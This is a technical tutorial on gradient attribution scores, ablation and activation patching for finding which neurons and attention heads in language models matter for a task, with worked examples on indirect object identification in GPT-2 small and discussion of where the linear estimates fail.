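# Gradient scores, masks and ablation for finding which neurons and attention heads matter for a task

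## Neurons, heads and the tests of whether they matter

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. A common task in the field is localisation, which means finding the parts, or components, that a language model uses to carry out a task it performs well. The components considered here are attention heads and neurons. A large network has too many components to run an experiment on each, so researchers often screen them first. They score every component with a calculation that takes little compute and uses gradients (the derivatives also used in training), then switch off the highest-scoring components and see whether performance falls.

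The method grew out of network pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network so that it needs less compute to run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, credit the gradient estimate behind many screens to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), who wanted faster image networks. In 2019, two groups found that a language model could lose a sizeable fraction of its attention heads with little harm to its performance. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, trace the study of component importance to those results.

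### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Take the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent model should predict "Mary" next, because John is the one giving. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and worked out in detail how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is an old and tiny model, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) runs it on the same model.

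The computation starts with a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the next layer works on the result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the sum. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions. At the last word of the example ("to"), a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of the stream at those positions, passes it through fixed matrices and adds the result to the stream at "to". If nearly all the weight falls on "Mary", the head in effect copies information about Mary to the position where the model produces the next word. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small that do this, and named them Name Mover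 Heads.

A neuron works within a single position. It belongs to the layer's feed-forward block (the MLP), which comes after the attention heads. The neuron multiplies the stream by a fixed input vector and puts the result through a non-linear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Neurons far outnumber heads. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

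At the last position, then, the final state of the stream is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{token}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h} o_h + \sum_{\text{neurons } u} n_u\, w_u ,$$

where $o_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds, $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is its output vector. (The formula omits bias terms.) After a normalisation step, one more matrix turns $x_{\text{final}}$ into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

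Measuring a component's importance by its term in this sum captures only its direct contribution to the logits. Every head and neuron also supplies part of the input to the layers above it, so removing one changes later terms too, and the total effect can be larger or smaller than the direct contribution.

### One prompt pair and one number

Before anyone can say that a component matters for a task, they need a number that measures performance on a prompt, the task metric. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference,

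$$m = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} .$$

Across 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one in GPT-2 small. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable ($e^{3.56}$). The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the model can rank the right name above the wrong one while ranking a third word above both.

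The choice of metric affects which components appear to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference for exploratory work because components add to logits in a roughly linear way. Probability is less suitable because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse for this purpose because it misses components that contribute a good deal without changing whether any answer is correct.

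Most of these experiments also need a prompt pair: a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a controlled way. The pair used from here on is

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (right answer: Mary)
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (right answer: John)

Changing one word turns the logit difference $m$ from positive to negative, while the grammar, topic and pair of names stay the same. A head that only registers that the next word should be a name would produce much the same output on both prompts, so comparing them won't find it, even if the model would do badly without it. If the corrupted prompt had said "Charlie gave a drink to", no name would occur twice, and the comparison would also pick up the components that detect a repeated name. Saying that a component "matters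 for IOI" therefore always means that it matters for the difference between the prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda stress this limit, which is easy to forget when reading a chart of the results.

### Sensitivity, necessity, sufficiency

People use "this head matters" for three different claims, and each has its own test.

Sensitivity means that a small change in the component's output would change the metric. The gradient $\partial m / \partial a$, the derivative of the metric $m$ with respect to the component's activation $a$, measures this sensitivity at the network's current activations. It is useful because one backward pass computes it for every component. But a component can have a large gradient even if its activation is the same on both prompts of the pair, and such a component cannot explain why the answers differ. Attribution patching, the score that Kramár and colleagues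 study, therefore multiplies the gradient by the change in activation between the prompts. The product is still a linear extrapolation, so it can be far off when the metric responds nonlinearly to the activation.

A component is necessary if the task fails without it. Researchers test this with ablation, running the clean prompt while replacing the component's output with something uninformative. A component is sufficient if its clean activation is enough to restore the right answer on a corrupted prompt. To test this, researchers run the corrupted prompt and paste in the component's activation from the clean one.

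| Intervention | Prompt the model runs on | Value that replaces the component's output | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | clean | zeros | the answer "Mary" breaks |
| Mean ablation | clean | its average over a set of reference prompts | the answer "Mary" breaks |
| Resample ablation, or patching from corrupted to clean ("noising") | clean | its value on the corrupted prompt | the answer "Mary" breaks |
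| Patching from clean to corrupted ("denoising") | corrupted | its value on the clean prompt | the answer "Mary" returns |

The last two rows are the two directions of activation patching. Either direction takes three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains in an account for non-experts: one pass on each prompt, and a third on the prompt under test with one activation swapped in from the other. For the noising direction, the effect of component $c$ on one prompt pair is

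$$I(c) = m(\text{clean prompt, with } c \text{ at its corrupted value}) - m(\text{clean prompt}),$$

and Kramár and colleagues define the component's contribution as the absolute value of this quantity's average over many pairs.

The choice of replacement value matters more than the table suggests. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this, got noisy results from zero ablation, and switched to means. The effect of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the fact that some name occurs twice, which is the information the task requires. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, which removed the duplication but kept the grammar. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching rather than zero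 or mean ablation in most situations, partly because it tends to keep the network closer to states that it reaches on real text. Different ablations can rank components differently, and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code can ablate the wrong quantity.

A component can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it, and the reverse is also possible. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a tiny circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one on the clean prompt breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring only one on the corrupted prompt doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both and noising finds neither, because the answer survives as long as one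 input is intact. The AND gate shows that a patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component matters, although *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network.

GPT-2 small has something like an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other late-layer heads that do not normally copy the name had started copying it. The Name Mover Heads therefore look nearly dispensable by the test of necessity, although they supply much of the answer in the intact network.

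Patching and deletion can disagree even in a network where no component compensates for the loss of another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised model in which components' contributions simply add up. Suppose two heads each add +3 to $m$ on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, and nothing else contributes, so the totals are +6 and −2. On the corrupted prompt, deleting one head changes the total to −1, so the answer is still John. Patching in that head's clean value instead changes the total to +2, so the answer flips to Mary. The same holds for the other head. A patch moves the metric by the difference between a component's values on the two prompts (here 4), while a deletion moves it by the component's value on the current prompt (here 1), and neither number puts a bound on the other. The proof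 shows that such a gap is possible, but real transformers are not additive in this way and Khemais's supporting experiments use small networks on synthetic tasks, so how common the gap is remains an open question.

"Sufficient" also needs care, because a late component's output already reflects the work of earlier components. Pasting a Name Mover Head's clean output into the corrupted run carries over whatever earlier heads did to steer it towards Mary, so even a full recovery would not show that this head solves the task alone. With a symmetric pair like the one above, the metric $m$ also starts well below zero on the corrupted prompt, so a patch that merely breaks the model, leaving both names equally likely, raises $m$ to zero and looks like half a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names separately for this reason.

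### The screen in four steps

Direct intervention costs at least one forward pass per component, and the bill grows quickly. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7 \cdot 10^9$ neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, if each neuron at each position counts separately. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. Hence the usual procedure:

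1. Choose the prompts (or prompt pairs) and the task metric.
2. Compute a gradient score for every component, and average over the prompts.
3. Rank the components by the size of their scores.
4. Intervene directly on the highest-ranked ones, by ablation or patching, and keep those with a real effect. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification.

*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) is a typical recent example, using a model that makes decisions from patients' notes. One backward pass scores all 1,600 attention heads. Exact mean ablation then tests the 40 highest-scoring heads at each decision, plus 16 that have ranked highest overall so far. Necessity is the share of the model's decision margin that the ablation removes (above 1, the decision flips). Sufficiency is tested by copying the heads' outputs into the model's run on another patient's note. The paper reports that its gradient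 scores are only moderately faithful to the exact effects, and its evaluation of each set of heads relies on interventions alone. It also compares the selected heads with equally large sets of random heads. This is a sensible control because a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top 40, even if none of them affects the decision.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) goes further on step 4. After a first screen, it patches the top 50 heads, measures necessity and sufficiency separately, and keeps the 20 with the best combined result. It then runs a second search that suppresses a growing group of heads together, each time adding the head whose suppression does the most additional damage. Testing heads one at a time can miss redundant ones, as the Name Mover result shows, and a joint search is more likely to find them.

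Step 4 can show with a few forward passes that a highly ranked head is useless, but it doesn't catch important heads that the gradient score ranks too low. If the score ranks an important head 900th out of 1,600, nobody intervenes on that head, so the error goes unnoticed. How often this happens depends on what the gradient score estimates and where that estimate is inaccurate.

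## What a gradient score estimates and why it can be wrong

Ablation and patching both replace a component's activation $a$ with another value, $a+d$, and differ only in the choice of $d$. A gradient score estimates the effect of this replacement by extrapolating linearly from the network's current state.

### One derivative, several ablations

Let $m(a)$ be the task metric as a function of one component's activation, with everything before the component fixed and everything after it free to respond. Taylor's theorem gives

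$$m(a+d) - m(a) = g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + R ,$$

where $g = \partial m/\partial a$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and $R$ collects everything of higher order. The usual gradient scores keep $g \cdot d$ and drop the rest.

$d$ determines which intervention the score estimates. Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is $a = 3$ on the clean prompt, 2.5 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on average over a reference set, and the gradient is $g = 0.4$.

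| Intervention | Displacement $d$ | Estimated change in $m$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | $0 - 3 = -3$ | −1.2 |
| Mean ablation | $2 - 3 = -1$ | −0.4 |
| Patching from corrupted to clean | $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$ | −0.2 |

This head looks six times as important under zero ablation as under patching, even though the gradient is the same. A head with a large output that varies little between prompts will rank high on the score in the first row and low on the score in the last row.

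The first row is the score known as gradient times activation, $g\cdot a$, with the sign reversed. It is a linearised zero ablation. Another common score comes from putting a gate on the head, a factor $\xi$ that multiplies its output and equals 1 in the normal network. The derivative of the metric with respect to the gate is

$$\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial \xi}\right|_{\xi=1} = g\cdot a ,$$

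the same number again, since closing the gate is zero ablation. A third version multiplies the head's attention weights by their gradients and adds up the products. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, list it as Taylor-based importance. A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so before anyone takes absolute values this sum also equals $g \cdot a$.

The last row of the table is attribution patching in the noising direction, for which Kramár and colleagues evaluate the gradient on the clean prompt. To estimate the effect of denoising, you need the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which can be very different.

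Some scores that use gradients estimate none of these interventions. Guo and Sheridan propose one for pruning. By default, they differentiate the norm (size) of the model's output with respect to each of the three weight matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values. (The match between a query and a key sets how strongly one position attends to another, and the values are what the head copies.) The score is the product of the norms of the three gradients. It can therefore be computed without a right answer, although they note that a task loss would also work in place of the output norm.

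A weight gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to a small change in the weight, but not how large a change ablation makes. Suppose a component computes $a = w u$ from an input $u$, and $g$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $a$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $g u$, while zero ablation changes the metric by about $-g w u$. If $g u = 2$, the gradient norm is 2 whether $w$ is 0.01 or 3, but the estimated change from ablation is $-0.02$ in the first case and $-6$ in the second. Rescaling weights can also change the score without changing the effect of ablation. If a head's value matrix is multiplied by 10 and its output matrix is divided by 10, the network computes the same function and every ablation has the same effect, but the norm of the value gradient falls tenfold, which lowers the head's score.

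Such a score can still be useful for pruning. When Guo and Sheridan removed about 80% of the heads in BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%, and choosing heads by this score worked better than choosing them at random or by attention entropy (a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention). But a small score doesn't imply a small ablation effect. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token at every position has query and key gradients close to zero, so the product is close to zero however much the head contributes.

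### The terms that the linear estimate drops

The leading error of a first-order score is $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$, where $d$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ is the Hessian. Doubling $d$ doubles the estimate but quadruples this error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the remaining error $R$ satisfies $|R| \le L\lVert d\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the line from $a$ to $a+d$.

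The metric responds to a neuron through all the later layers, and most of the curvature comes from them rather than from the neuron's own activation function, which is easy to inspect. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole response was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the activation function, with almost no correlation between the two ($r = 0.04$). They correct the estimate by adding the second-order term for the whole network, which they compute with an extra backward pass.

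The correction assumes a smooth function. A piecewise linear function, such as a network of ReLU units (which output $\max(0, x)$), has zero second derivative everywhere except at its kinks. If the displacement crosses a kink, the first-order estimate can be badly wrong, and the second-order term doesn't reveal the error because it is zero.

### Saturation

Attention weights come from a softmax, so the weight a head puts on "Mary" is $e^x/(e^x + C)$, where $x$ is the raw attention score for Mary and $C$ is the total for all the other tokens. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key varies, this is a sigmoid of $x$, up to a shift. Setting $C = 1$ removes the shift and leaves

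$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Suppose a late head attends to Mary because of information from an earlier head, and patching the earlier head moves $x$ from 6 to −6. The late head's weight on Mary drops from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope of the sigmoid at $x=6$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma) \approx 0.00247$, and multiplying it by the displacement of −12 gives an estimated change of −0.030. The estimate is about 34 times too small because the late head already puts nearly all its attention on Mary at $x=6$, where a small change in $x$ barely changes the weight. Such an underestimate can cause a false negative in a screen, where the score ranks a component low even though intervening on it has a large effect.

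Adding higher-order terms doesn't make the estimate accurate here. It becomes −0.21 with the second-order term, −0.91 after adding the third and −2.96 after adding the fourth, which is impossible because a weight between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around 6 converges only for steps shorter than about 6.8, and this step is 12. Splitting it into several shorter steps and computing a gradient for each gives a much better estimate. With four equal steps, the gradients at the midpoints (4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5) average 0.080, and multiplying by −12 gives −0.96.

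The estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the raw score is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the true change has size 0.4975 in either direction. The gradient at the clean prompt gives an estimate of 0.015. At the corrupted prompt, the sigmoid is at its steepest, with a slope of 0.25, so the estimate is 1.5, which is three times too large.

Overestimates also occur with a simple threshold. In an example adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), the output is $\max(y-1, 0)$ and the neuron's activation is $y = 1.1$. The output is 0.1, so removing the neuron can lower it by at most 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1. Verification catches this kind of error, but not the false negative above.

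### Cancellation

Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect on the metric of +2.0 and an indirect effect, through later components, of −1.8, for a total of +0.2. The linear estimate is usually good for the direct effect, which passes through little more than the final normalisation, and worse for the indirect effect, which passes through softmaxes and activation functions. If the score gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −2.0, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking. With these effect sizes, any relative error in the indirect effect is multiplied by 1.8/0.2, or nine, in the total.

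Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern by dividing each component's direct effect by its total effect. In this example, the ratio would be 10. They examined three false negatives from MLP blocks that a correction for cancellation had largely fixed. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain it.

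A small total effect can also be accurate. In GPT-2 small, other heads make up for missing Name Mover Heads, which is known as self-repair. This is a negative indirect effect, and it shows up in exact ablation as much as in the gradient. The component has both a total effect of 0.2 and a direct contribution of 2.0, and which one matters depends on the research question.

Effects can also cancel across prompts. If a component raises the metric by 2 on half the prompt pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate on each pair before averaging, which gives 2. But the score then no longer estimates a component's contribution as they define it, because they define it as the absolute value of the average effect, which is zero here.

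### Redundancy

An OR gate, for which either input is enough, can take this form:

$$m = \min(1,\ a+b), \qquad a = b = 1 .$$

Removing $a$ leaves the output at $\min(1, 1) = 1$, and so does removing $b$. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at this point is zero for both inputs, because their sum is 2 and a small change leaves it well above 1.

The gradient score gives the exact effect of each single ablation here, but it misses the joint effect, as does any test of one component at a time. For a smooth function, part of the joint effect appears in the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian. If components $i$ and $j$ change together, the second-order estimate of the total effect gains a term $d_i^\top H_{ij} d_j$ that neither component's score includes. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A model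 with 1,600 heads has nearly 1.3 million pairs. In the example above, even the pairwise term is zero because the function is flat around the current point.

When an output needs both inputs, as in $m = ab$ with $a = b = 1$, removing either input lowers $m$ by 1, and gradient times activation correctly gives 1 for each. The two scores add up to 2, but removing both inputs lowers $m$ by only 1. Including the cross term gives the exact change: $-1 - 1 + (-1)(-1) = -1$. Adding up single-component scores can therefore overstate the importance of a group as well as understate it. Products like this are common in transformers, where attention weights multiply values and many recent MLP blocks multiply two projections of the same input.

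Removing components one after another and rescoring after each removal can expose redundancy. Once $b$ is gone, the output is $\min(1, a)$, and removing $a$ now lowers it by 1. Guo and Sheridan recompute their scores after pruning each head because, they argue, earlier scores become outdated as the remaining gradients change.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

The four short steps that repaired the saturated attention weight are a coarse version of integrated gradients. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as pixels. It needs a baseline $x'$, for example a black image, and follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

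$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the advantage over gradient times activation with a network that computes $y = 2x$ and then $\min(y, 1)$. (The paper prints max, but its values fit min.) At $x = 1$ the output is flat, so gradient times activation gives the hidden unit $y$ a score of 0, although the whole output passes through it. Along the path from $x = 0$, the gradient with respect to $y$ is 1 until $y$ reaches 1, then 0, so the unit gets the full score of 1.

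Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the path. The table shows this for the redundant pair, listing each input's score when the pair goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ along different paths and when only one input changes.

| Path for $\min(1, a+b)$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rise together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ rises first, then $b$ | 1 | 0 |
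| $b$ rises first, then $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ rises alone, $b$ stays at 1 | 0 | – |
| $b$ rises alone, $a$ stays at 1 | – | 0 |

On the joint path the function is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each input has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its score is 0.5. The scores in each of the first three rows add up to 1, as completeness requires. In the last two rows the output stays at its maximum throughout, so the score is 0. This is the exact effect of ablating one component because, when only one component moves, integrating its gradient gives the difference between the metric at the two ends of the path, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

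A joint-path score of 0.5 for a component whose removal changes nothing looks like an error if the next step is to ablate components one by one, but it is informative if the next step is to ablate the top scorers together. The joint path also gives 0.5 to each input of the product $ab$, where removing either input destroys the output, so the joint score doesn't distinguish redundancy from mutual dependence. Single paths do, giving 0 to each component of the redundant pair and 1 to each input of the product. A joint-path score can therefore hint at redundancy when it is larger than the effect of exactly ablating that component alone, and at mutual dependence when it is smaller.

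### Conductance

Neurons and heads sit in the middle of a network, where they are not inputs that a researcher sets directly. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended integrated gradients to them by asking how much of the attribution flows through a given hidden unit $y$. They called this quantity conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

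The formula looks expensive because it involves every input separately. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum collapses. As $\alpha$ increases, each input moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule the sum of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ is just the rate at which $y$ itself moves. This leaves

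$$\mathrm{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\big),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $n$ equally spaced points between baseline and input. At each point the calculation takes one gradient and multiplies it by how far the neuron has just moved. The steps need not be equal, since a neuron can stay silent for most of the path and then switch on.

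A neuron gets zero conductance if it never changes along the path, or if the output is insensitive to it whenever it does change. Neurons can have nonzero conductance even when the output stays flat, because one can raise the output while another lowers it by the same amount, giving them equal and opposite scores. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the method to a cross-encoder (a model that reads a search query and a document together and scores the match). It offers the simpler intuition that changing neurons are unimportant if the output stays flat, which is a reasonable guide but fails when neurons cancel in this way.

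Without multiplying the gradient by the unit's movement, a score can have the wrong sign. Internal influence, an earlier measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise, averages the gradient along the path without this multiplication. Suppose a hidden unit takes the value $-x$ and the network outputs that value unchanged. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ lowers the output by 1, but internal influence gives the unit a score of +1 because the gradient of the output with respect to the unit is +1 throughout. Conductance multiplies that gradient by the unit's change of −1, so its score of −1 matches the change in the output.

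How well conductance matches ablation depends on how the ablation is done. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested several scores on an image classifier, using 100 images. For each score, they took the ten highest-ranked filters per image (a filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places), removed them one at a time, and correlated the score with the drop in the predicted label's logit. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for the raw activation. Each score was tested on its own top filters, so small differences between the correlations mean little. They attribute the top result to the test, since removing one filter is close to taking a gradient with a large step. Conductance follows a joint path, on which everything changes at once, so it doesn't quite estimate the effect of removing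 a single filter.

Conductance was no more accurate than a single gradient when Shrikumar and colleagues tested both on a larger group of neurons. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the summed scores. Conductance with ten steps had a mean absolute error of 457.9 in the first layer and 255.5 in the second. Multiplying the gradient at the actual input by each neuron's total change takes much less computation and did as well (457.3 and 255.3). Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the change in output only when every neuron in the layer is reset, not when a subset is. They warned against expecting such a tie elsewhere, because of saturation. In language models, Zhang and Wang have since found that averaging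 the gradient along a separate path for each head works better than a single gradient on all nine tasks where they ran both.

### Rival versions for language models

Conductance is the most direct extension of integrated gradients, but recent work on language models mostly uses other methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the formulas in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and regret that recent benchmarks leave out conductance.

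The version called IG-inputs follows the same path as conductance, with the whole input moving from baseline to actual value, but it averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified path integral that approximates conductance if the neuron's activation changes at a roughly constant rate. The activation of a neuron with a threshold doesn't change that way. Suppose it stays at 0 for the first three quarters of the path and then rises to 1, while the gradient of the output with respect to it is 1 for the first three quarters and 0 afterwards. The neuron's conductance is 0 because its activation changes only where the gradient is 0. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 0.75 by the total change of 1, giving a score of 0.75.

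IG-activations keeps the prompt fixed and moves the activation from its baseline value to its actual value, letting later layers respond. This is exact if only one component moves, but it takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B at ten steps each. If all the components move together, ten passes are enough to score all of them, but the scores then include interactions between components, as with the redundant pair. Arora and colleagues give the formula for one neuron at a time but count ten backward passes in total, so large groups of neurons presumably share a path in their experiments.

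| Version | What moves | What multiplies the gradient | Equals the exact single ablation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | the input, and everything with it | the neuron's movement at each step | no |
| IG-inputs | the input, and everything with it | the neuron's total change | no |
| IG-activations, one component | that component alone | its total change | yes, with enough steps |
| IG-activations, many components | all of them together | each one's total change | no, unless they don't interact |

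In practice, adding steps may not make the estimate more accurate. On one task with the model Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report that the per-head version had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. An approximation to an exact integral should improve with more steps, so something else must be limiting it, perhaps a mismatch between the path and the patch it is supposed to reproduce.

All these versions need a baseline, which has the same role as $d$ in the first-order score. With prompt pairs, the natural choice is the activation on the corrupted prompt. When a prompt has no natural counterpart, Arora and colleagues use zero, so the score estimates what the neuron's whole activation contributes rather than what the neuron contributes to the difference between two prompts.

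Some methods integrate over quantities other than activations. Guo and Sheridan describe a method from 2020 that scales the attention weights of all the heads in a layer from zero to their actual values, scores every entry of each head's attention matrix, and uses the largest score as the head's importance. This is a joint path over the layer, and keeping only the largest entry gives up completeness. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025) scales a neuron's weights from zero to their trained values. In the gated MLP blocks it studies, setting those weights to zero makes the neuron's output zero, so integrating over one neuron at a time would again give the effect of zero ablation.

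Ali and colleagues also show how much a score depends on its metric. They differentiate the model's largest logit, so a high score marks a neuron that supports the model's current choice, whether or not that choice is right. They then search for a layer where deleting the highest-scoring neurons helps. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 44.90% to 49.68%. Using the same scores to pick out the neurons needed for correct answers would therefore have selected neurons that were lowering accuracy.

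### Changing the backward pass instead

Integration takes several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which needs only one. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats certain non-linear operations as linear by holding part of each one constant. For instance, the activation function SiLU computes $x\,\sigma(x)$, and RelP freezes $\sigma(x)$ at its current value. It also freezes the attention weights and the scale factor in the normalisation step, and it halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply each other. The score is the change in activation times this modified gradient.

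For SiLU with a zero baseline, the trick of freezing $\sigma(x)$ is exact. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $x \approx -1.28$, where its slope is zero, so gradient times activation gives 0. The frozen version has slope $\sigma(x) \approx 0.22$ there, so it gives $-1.28 \times 0.22 \approx -0.28$, which is the whole output. The halving rule also makes the scores for a product $ab$ add up to the output. When $ab = 1$, each factor gets a score of 0.5, as it does with the joint path. Because the scores split the output between the factors, neither matches the effect of removing one factor, which is 1.

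On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP chose better sets of components than integrated gradients in almost every setting. But freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a component has by changing those weights. In the saturation example, an earlier head changes the answer by redirecting a later head's attention from Mary to John. The ordinary gradient estimates this change as −0.030, when the true value is −0.995. With frozen attention weights the estimate is exactly zero, and it would still be zero in the middle of the sigmoid, where the ordinary gradient works well.

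## Running a screen over a large prompt set

A ranking from a single prompt pair partly reflects incidental wording, such as which of two names is more common, so researchers average the scores over hundreds or thousands of pairs. The gradient calculation takes only a few lines of code. Most of the judgement is in choosing the prompts and the metric, and a poor choice affects every later step.

### Building the prompt pairs

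Both prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because the calculation subtracts their activations position by position. For IOI this means choosing single-token names. Kramár and colleagues applied the same rule to the places in a factual-recall pair (Barcelona and Spain against Beijing and China). Common words are more likely to be single tokens, so a screen built this way mostly describes how the model handles common words.

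Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embedding of a key word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the word for a similar one, using exact patching on GPT-2 models. On factual recall, noise gave a peak in the MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping did, and on IOI the two methods identified different heads. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. The evidence is tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. Large recent screens still use swaps. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built pairs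 of prompts this way for 46 tasks, from subject–verb agreement ("the key is", "the keys are") to addition (86 + 15 against 86 + 16).

Which word is swapped also matters. The Mary and John prompts are identical up to the comma. Since no position receives information from later ones, every activation before the swapped word is the same on both prompts and scores zero, so only the last five positions ("John gave a drink to") can have nonzero scores. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the name after the comma, patching detected only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, nearly every variant of patching detected all three. They recommend trying several swaps.

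The next step is to discard the pairs that the model gets wrong, since they show no correct behaviour to locate. For a symmetric pair, the model must answer both prompts correctly. If it answers 80% of prompts correctly and its errors are independent, 64% of pairs remain, so 1,000 usable pairs require about 1,560 candidates. The test can be loose (the model ranks the right name above the wrong one) or strict (it ranks the right name above every other word).

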